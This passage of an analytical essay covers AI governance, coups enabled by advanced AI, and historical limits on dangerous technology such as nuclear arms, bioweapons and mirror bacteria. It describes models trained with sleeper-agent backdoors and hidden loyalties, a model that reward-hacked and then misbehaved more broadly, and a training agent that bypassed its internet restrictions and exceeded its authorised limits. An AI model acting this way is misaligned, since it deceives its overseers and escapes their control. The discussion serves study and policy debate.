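In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue more broadly that technology can develop in many directions, and that the people with the most power, including the power to persuade, choose among them. Medieval English landlords, for example, made peasants grind their grain at the lord's mill and charged them for it. The watermill saved a great deal of labour, but the peasants got little of the benefit.

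Acemoglu and Johnson explain how this can happen even in a free market. An employer decides whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add, and that amount can fall while output per worker rises. Suppose ten people in a workshop make 100 chairs a week, and a machine then lets one person make all 100. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but a second worker would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise wages. A different machine might let each of the ten make new kinds of furniture, which would make an extra worker worth more than before. Firms can often choose which kind of machine to develop, and workers do better when they have unions or votes to influence that choice.

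The book is more about wages and democracy than catastrophe, but it matters to planetary risk because it disputes the assumption, made in many of the economists' models, that "capability" simply grows. If people choose which capabilities to develop, they can decline to develop some of them. Dafoe would answer that military rivals have much less choice than furniture makers.

In this argument, good intentions are not enough to prevent harm. Acemoglu and Johnson give the example of Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal and was sure he could dig another at sea level through Panama. He sincerely expected it to benefit humanity, but about 22,000 people died before the company collapsed in 1889. De Lesseps needed someone able to overrule him, and a kinder man with the same confidence might have done no better. The book therefore proposes spreading power among more people rather than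 giving it to better ones.

### The case for a democratic lead

A third group of writers worries mainly about which country will develop advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model assumed a single planner for the whole world, but he took a very different view of politics in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), which he published after leaving OpenAI. He thought it plausible that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, he argued, and might make ten years of progress in one. Whoever controlled the resulting systems would have a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over countries with nuclear weapons.

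He concluded that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. He complained that AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them, and expected the American government to take charge of the work. He also argued that a lead was good for safety, because a country that was a year or two ahead, rather than two months, could spend six months making its systems safe without losing its lead.

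By 2026 Anthropic held much the same view of China. In a May paper comparing two scenarios for 2028, the company argued that democracies must lead in AI. It thought they already had a large advantage in computing power and mainly had to avoid wasting it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines, deny both to adversaries, and defend one another. Members would have to give up using AI for repression. Other countries could join if they met the same standards, and he hoped all eventually would.

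In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and allies also matter. Amodei's comparison of marines with swordsmen assumes the answer, because the marines would win only if they had brought rifles and ammunition. A country with brilliant weapon designs but few factories would be in a weaker position than those marines.

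*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, raises a different objection, that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people. Amodei himself thinks the Chinese would suffer most from their government's use of AI. The danger to other countries depends on whether a state is aggressive abroad, and some democracies have been. A Chinese official would not be much reassured that the United States is a democracy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites a report that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency, an American spy service, to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

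Advocates of a lead can answer that intentions change, and a government with no opposition at home can change its mind about its neighbours without anyone else's consent. This is a good reason to prefer a democracy, as long as it remains democratic.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. They consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. The likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Such people might start without a plan to take over, wanting only a little more power.

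Their first mechanism, which Kulveit and colleagues also feared, is AI that replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse a ruler's orders. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third official in line carried out the order, but the resignations alerted the public that something was badly wrong, and Nixon was out of office within a year. If software had processed the dismissal, there would have been no resignations to alert the public.

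The more accomplices a plot needs, the more likely it is to fail. Suppose it fails if any of them refuses, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of going along. A plot that needs 20 people then has about a 1 per cent chance of getting them all, while one that needs three has a 51 per cent chance. A thousand robots running the same program would probably all make the same decision, so they count as roughly one accomplice. The calculation exaggerates the protection that people give today, because they don't decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win.

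AI would not necessarily obey a ruler in this way, and Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure to make it follow the law. But they describe how a rushed army might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling what they should do when the two conflict. A model also has less information about its situation than a soldier does and is easier to deceive, as the hackers of 2025 apparently did with only a cover story.

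The second mechanism is hidden loyalty. A model could appear to serve the public while working for one person. An executive whose company had replaced most of its engineers with AI could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and no other human would need to know. Each generation would then make its successor loyal to him, until an army bought some of these systems.

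Two experiments provide some evidence on whether auditors would notice a hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could use the model but could not examine its inner workings or training data, and many outside inspectors would have the same limits. A fixed trigger is much simpler than a loyalty that adapts to circumstances, and Davidson and colleagues say that nobody could easily put such a loyalty into a leading model today without others noticing.

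The third mechanism is exclusive access to the best systems. Davidson and colleagues estimate how many copies one company could run in 2030 by dividing its computing power by the amount that a human brain uses, both in operations per second:

copies = 10²³ ÷ (10¹³ to 10¹⁷) = 1 million to 10 billion

The range is enormous because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. The estimate also assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as people do. Even the low figure would give one person a staff larger than most armies. That person could use it to design weapons in secret, without employees who might talk to a journalist, or to take control of robots the army already had. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, so plotters would not have to defeat all of it.

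This concern conflicts with the usual remedy for misuse, which is to restrict access. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release so that hackers could not use it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the American government ordered the company in June 2026 to cut off all foreigners from its two newest models. Each restriction keeps a dangerous tool away from many people and leaves it with a few. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share such systems with several independent organizations, which would prevent a monopoly without giving everyone access.

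Davidson and colleagues think a coup in one country could lead to a planetary catastrophe if that country was far ahead in AI, because its new rulers might then dominate the rest of the world and use AI to stay in power indefinitely. They make no claim about how many leaders would try.

If every leader meant well, most of these plots would disappear. Some might remain, because Davidson and colleagues note that someone could seize power believing that a catastrophe would follow if he didn't. The test also replaces the leaders only once, while real countries keep choosing new ones. Suppose one leader in 20 would take over if he could do it alone. In a country that has ten leaders in 50 years, the chance that at least one of them tries is about 40 per cent. The share of bad leaders may be no higher than it was in 1973, but subordinates could once stop them, and they lose that power when AI can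 do their work.

### How Amodei weighs the risks

Amodei asks readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appear in one country in about 2027. A security adviser would want to know whether the newcomers were hostile, whether terrorists could hire them and whether a dictator controlled them. These questions represent the dangers of AI autonomy, misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power. He also worries about unemployment and unforeseeable side effects. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he wrote the essay to jar others into a debate.

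Amodei takes the risk of autonomous AI seriously but rejects the claim of Yudkowsky and Soares that disaster is the default. He thinks they picture a machine with one fixed goal, whereas real models pick up many humanlike characters from the text they learn from. This variety counts against their argument, but it also makes the models less predictable. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where it could. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began misbehaving in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling it that cheating was welcome in those tasks. Amodei fears that training contains many such traps and that developers will discover some of them too late.

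On misuse for destruction, he argues that people with the skill to make a plague tend to be stable and have a lot to lose, so ability and motive may be negatively correlated. AI could break this link by giving an expert's skills to an angry loner. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the skills, one in a million wants to make a plague, and skilled people are a tenth as likely as others to want to. Out of a billion people, we should expect about 0.01 to have both the skills and the motive. If everyone had the skills, we should expect 1,000.

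Amodei nevertheless thinks the seizure of power deserves more worry, and probably much more, than destruction by small groups. He does not say how either compares with AI autonomy. Anyone can destroy something that is hard to defend, but seizing power means overcoming everyone else, so that danger comes from those who are already strong. Among those who might seize power, he puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, including his own. He admits that listing AI companies is awkward for him.

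The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei's essay plays down the central danger by calling it "autonomy risks" and does not answer the arguments that the danger is real. He adds that Amodei imagines AI reaching the level of a country of geniuses and then more or less stopping there. This seems true of the essay's thought experiment. An adviser who can still bargain with the geniuses, spy on them or arm against them is better placed than one facing something far beyond any human.

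In January Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on developing it. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He had become alarmed at how much AI was speeding up its own development and at the attack on Hugging Face. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still held that a slowdown must not allow China to overtake the United States and its allies.

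### Can anyone control it?

The main technology-centred reply is that a good controller is no use if the system cannot be controlled. Let u be the chance that nobody can control the most advanced AI, and b the chance that whoever does control it will abuse it. If either means disaster, then

chance of disaster = u + (1 − u) × b

If u is 30 per cent and b is 20 per cent, the total is 44 per cent. Perfectly benevolent controllers would lower it to 30 per cent, and a perfect method of control would lower it to 20 per cent. If u is only 5 per cent, the total is 24 per cent, and benevolent controllers would remove most of it. Nobody knows either number, but much of the disagreement between the two camps is about u. Yudkowsky and Soares put it close to 100 per cent, which makes b almost irrelevant.

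A coup could connect the two dangers that the formula treats as separate. Davidson and colleagues note that plotters might unknowingly use a misaligned AI, succeed for a while and then lose power to it. People who fear only a runaway AI therefore also have a reason to guard against coups. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups*, an online post of their work, explains that the plot itself would make this loss of power easier. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and could not easily use other people to keep it in check because the plan was to do without them.

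On the actor-centred view, u is not fixed either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated November, Amodei (2026) argues that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Good intentions would help with some of these factors, since a developer who cares about strangers has more reason to wait. But good intentions don't supply the knowledge needed to see inside a model, which nobody fully has yet.

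### Does trying to lead make the race worse?

The other reply is that trying to put AI in the right hands makes everyone hurry. Current Affairs compares a bloc of armed democracies with the alliances of 1914, which turned a local conflict into a world war. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gave part of the answer within days of the September essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes it as calling the proposed slowdown an attempt to hold China back and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

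Amodei answers that democracies can widen their lead by withholding chips from China, without building any faster themselves. They could then use part of the lead to be more careful. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, because a team in the model takes more precautions when it is further ahead. But the model assumes that the rival stays in the race and obeys its rules. A Chinese government that expected to fall permanently behind might steal the technology or threaten Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from. A country's lead over its rival also doesn't give any one of its companies a lead over the others. The United States could be two years ahead of China while OpenAI and Anthropic were two weeks apart, and then neither company could safely pause unless the other did too.

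For that reason Amodei wants laws or agreements that bind all the companies in democratic countries. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares his dislike of the commercial race but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The government is the obvious alternative, but Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins". A lead allows time for caution only if the people who hold it are willing to give up some of it.

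## What has been tried: limiting a technology, or limiting who may hold it

Keeping ahead of China is one way to limit who holds a dangerous technology. Governments and scientists have tried many others since 1946, and have sometimes tried to keep a technology from everyone. The record can't prove either view of the danger right, since a policy may fail even if the people behind it understood the problem. But it gives some idea of what each kind of limit requires of the people who must follow it.

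### Atomic energy and the bomb

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was the earliest and most drastic plan. A panel of advisers chaired by David Lilienthal wrote it, and a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, published it in March 1946. The advisers wanted only an international agency to carry out "intrinsically dangerous" activities, from mining uranium to making plutonium. They rejected a treaty that would let countries run reactors for power but forbid them to use the plutonium in bombs, because they thought no inspection could reliably stop a country from diverting the plutonium. If only good faith and policing stood in the way, they argued, the ban itself would encourage governments to cheat.

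Inspectors would then no longer have needed to judge intentions, such as what the owners of a national uranium mine wanted the uranium for. The plan would have made any such mine illegal, and opening one would have been a "red light". The agency would also have done its own research, because the advisers thought that an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognize new dangers.

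The advisers feared rivalry between governments more than the technology itself. They distrusted all governments equally, but thought the same plant would be far less dangerous if the agency ran it. Bernard Baruch took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties that no country could veto, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted those bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. It tested its own bomb in August 1949. Von Neumann later expected quarrels of this kind to defeat any such ban.

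The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, let some countries keep nuclear weapons and tried to limit how many countries had them. Five countries may have them because they had exploded one before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The treaty limits who may hold the weapons, but it does so by date and not by character, so Mao's China qualified while Sweden did not. The better argument for the treaty is that if each holder brings some chance of war or accident, fewer holders mean less danger, whoever they are.

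In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine countries have it today. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) gives an estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 per cent of them held by the United States and Russia. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries small, though many countries that could have built a bomb were relying on American protection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

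The five have done much less to keep their own side of the bargain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May the conference that reviews the NPT ended without agreement for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. Geo News reports that the drafters had already removed a direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START. The conference's president called the failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) described continuing divisions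 over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The treaty remains in force, but it is hard to defend a rule that lets only a few countries keep nuclear weapons while those countries are modernizing their arsenals.

### Germs and genes

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, restricts the purposes for which members may use biological agents. A member may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention has never had inspectors. Lilienthal's advisers would have expected a rule like this to be hard to enforce even with them, because the same fermenter serves both purposes and an inspector would have to find out what its owners intended.

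The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the real cause only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Well-meaning Soviet leaders would not have wanted to spread plague, so the actor-centred view explains much of this case. But fear of an American programme that no longer existed helped keep the Soviet one going, and inspections on both sides might have reduced that fear.

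Biologists meanwhile set limits on their own work. They had learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different species, and some worried that an altered bacterium might spread a new disease. In 1974 Paul Berg and several colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter laboratory precautions for riskier experiments. Some work also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The American government made similar rules a condition of funding in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the work turned out to be safer than people had feared.

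The scientists at Asilomar assumed that the danger came from accidents by well-meaning researchers, and they left biological weapons off the agenda. Their precautions worked well against accidents, because few laboratories could do the experiments and most of those depended on public money. But the organisms were probably never very dangerous, so the conference is weak evidence that the same precautions would contain a dangerous one.

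### Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium may now be a few decades away. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which contain the same atoms but are mirror images and, like left and right gloves, are not interchangeable. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. A laboratory might be able to make one, but evolution could never produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all of these molecules at once.

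In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries called on the world not to try to create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain that immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut up, a step that normally alerts the immune system, and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin or gut and the body clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply. The viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them.

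A mirror bacterium might survive on nutrients that have no handedness, as common bacteria such as *E. coli* can, even though most food has the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

Scientists who oppose creating mirror bacteria do not think containment would be enough. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical that does not exist in nature, but it might evolve to survive without the chemical, and someone who wanted a hardier version could remove the dependence fairly easily. Laboratories with the strictest precautions still have accidents. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. The benefits of creating a mirror cell are small compared with these risks, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules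 without one.

The substitution test gives an unusually clear result for mirror life, because the people who wanted to build it meant well. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that *Regenesis*, a book by George Church and Ed Regis, presented it as a safe form of biology that could not interact with ours. Despite his good intentions, Church apparently recognised the danger only through further analysis, and he later signed the warning.

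Even widespread agreement might not be enough. Suppose that 30 laboratories can build a mirror bacterium, that all of them want to do good, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of correctly judging it too dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong and goes ahead is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79

Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It gets worse as the number of laboratories grows, and it is a good reason for a binding rule even among people who trust one another's motives.

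Not everyone accepts the warning. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes a September 2025 workshop where participants held varying views about how mirror cells would fare in nature. One said evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and another thought it too early to settle on ways of reducing the risk. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a speaker at a Japanese symposium argued that making mirror life would speed up work on new drugs and materials such as mirror silk. Some of the uncertainty can be reduced safely. *Microbial Primer* suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which would indicate how well a mirror bacterium might grow on ordinary ones.

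Restrictions on mirror life so far mostly limit funding. ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have refused to fund such work, and that a UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises, to prepare for stronger government action. In a policy of 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not stop privately funded laboratories from doing the work, and stopping them would take a further law. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article about the policy, reported in September that no government had yet banned mirror life by law.

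The American policy contains both kinds of limit. It forbids funding for seven kinds of dangerous result, whoever the researcher is, and for any life-science research in a "country of concern", however harmless the project. The second rule could make the first harder to extend abroad. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published eleven days after the policy, argues that it hardly matters who builds the first mirror organism, because anyone's could be catastrophic. It calls for the United States to work with China above all, and to promise never to build one even if it suspects that others are trying. A country would give up less by making this promise than it does in most arms-control agreements, since it gains little from a weapon that would also kill its own crops and people.

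### AI: slowing the technology

Restraint is much harder when a technology promises enormous profits. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. They agreed that nobody should build superintelligence yet, though they would probably disagree about who should control it. The statement did not define the threshold for prohibiting a system or specify who would enforce the ban.

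Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* gives the strategic argument for such a limit. A rival watching someone approach AGI will expect the system either to escape control and threaten everyone, or to obey its owner and threaten the owner's enemies. Either way, the rival has a motive to attack. Lilienthal proposed an international agency to deal with the same problem in atomic energy. The essay concludes that no existing institution could house an AGI project safely, and that the race has to stop. The argument is strong if governments can see a breakthrough coming and believe it will be decisive. It is weaker if progress comes in steps that leave rivals a few months apart, because no single step would seem worth a war.

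By 2026 some proposals concerned the speed of AI development. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need rivals to agree, so they were bound to be slower.

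The companies also stopped some of their work after their agents had broken into other organizations' computers. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted hacking tests with outside partners and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

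A longer pause followed another incident. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

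These pauses show that a leading company can stop. But the companies decided for themselves when to stop and when to restart, and they stopped after something had gone wrong. In February, Anthropic had also withdrawn its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Semafor reported, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The people at the company were much the same, so the change is better evidence for the rivalry claim than for any decline in their intentions.

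### AI: choosing and supervising the holders

The American controls on chip exports apply the actor-centred view to whole countries. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, while American companies buy as many as they can. Nvidia, the leading maker, designed slightly weaker chips for China that the rules allowed, and the government tightened the rules a year later. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Such controls can slow a rival while they last, but selling exemptions suggests that the government doesn't believe its own case about the danger.

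Screening customers applies the same idea to individuals. In early September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to companies elsewhere with Chinese majority owners. According to the company, hackers linked to the Chinese state were using Claude that same month while posing as a security firm. A customer's intentions are harder to check than their papers. Biologists propose a form of screening that depends less on the customer's character. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, where a supplier can check the sequence as well as the buyer.

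In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies that spend a great deal on AI research, perhaps a billion dollars a year. Many proposed laws instead apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that this threshold is a poor guide to danger and soon goes out of date, since developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Rules for companies could cover how a company guards its secrets and what it does with models it never sells, and they would leave small developers alone.

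The attack on Hugging Face supports them on one point, since it mostly involved an unreleased research model and a law triggered by a product's release would have come too late. But if training becomes cheap, their proposal could miss a small company that builds something dangerous while spending too little to attract supervision.

California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, considers both the technology and who holds it. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a very large model and also take in more than $500 million a year. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require companies to have a plan and disclose it. They rely on executives being more careful when someone is watching, which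 is a sensible assumption even about well-meaning executives.

The federal government chose lighter supervision. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Associated Press called this an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could still help by finding the kind of missed warning that preceded the Hugging Face attack, if the company lets the auditor see it and somebody then acts. But the company pays the auditor, and Lilienthal's advisers had considered even inspection by an international body too weak to control the bomb.

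### Speeding up protection

A third approach is Bostrom's differential technological development, which means getting protection before the danger arrives. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). A technology can reduce risk by making another technology safer, as a containment building does for a reactor. It can also defend against harm, as a vaccine does, or replace something dangerous, as solar panels replace coal.

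Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants inventors to work on things that help people protect themselves without a powerful guardian, such as cleaner indoor air, better vaccines, secure software and tools for checking what is true online. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and which has governed itself unusually freely. The approach is attractive in this dispute because an air filter protects its owner whether a germ comes from a terrorist, a laboratory leak or a natural epidemic, and nobody has to decide who can be trusted with the filter.

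Buterin admits that this might not be enough against superintelligent AI. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that AI chips for large data centres be built to need new signatures each week from three international bodies. In an emergency, these bodies could withhold the signatures and cut the world's AI computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two. The signatures would work for every such chip or for none, so no country could exempt itself. This proposal is much closer to the 1946 plan than to defensive technology such as air filters, and it would need the same consent from rivals.

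Von Neumann would have objected that useful and harmful techniques are largely the same, so nobody can speed up only one kind. Suppose, for example, that a weapon will arrive in ten years and a defence in 15, and that each year between them carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 10 per cent. If researchers bring the defence forward by three years, the total risk falls to about 4 per cent. But if the same research also brings the weapon forward by three years, the gap is still five years and the risk remains about 10 per cent.

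Atomic energy provides evidence on both sides. Lilienthal's advisers hoped to "denature" bomb materials by mixing in isotopes that would make them useless for weapons but still usable as fuel. This hope spread so quickly that a group of scientists wrote a note, which accompanies *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, to correct public misunderstanding of how much safety denaturing offered. The idea worked quite well for uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, though the plants that prepare it can also enrich it further. The idea failed for plutonium, and the United States later disclosed that in 1962 it had exploded a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium.

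In AI, it is harder to separate safety research from work that advances the technology. In 2017, Christiano and others developed a way to train models on people's judgments of their behaviour, partly as safety research. It helped make chatbots follow instructions well enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success in 2022 then drew far more money into the race to develop AI. Some safety work is easier to separate, such as ways for governments to check one another's claims about AI without seeing the secrets behind them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks these could help prevent an arms race.

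The useful and dangerous parts of mirror biology are easier to separate than von Neumann's argument would suggest. Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on making individual mirror molecules for drugs, but would ban making a complete mirror genome or the full set of mirror proteins that a cell needs. Work that falls between these is disputed. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, could make mirror drugs far more cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. One participant in the National Academies workshop suggested that it might be the red line. Others questioned how hard it would be to get from a ribosome to a living cell, which nobody can safely test by building one.
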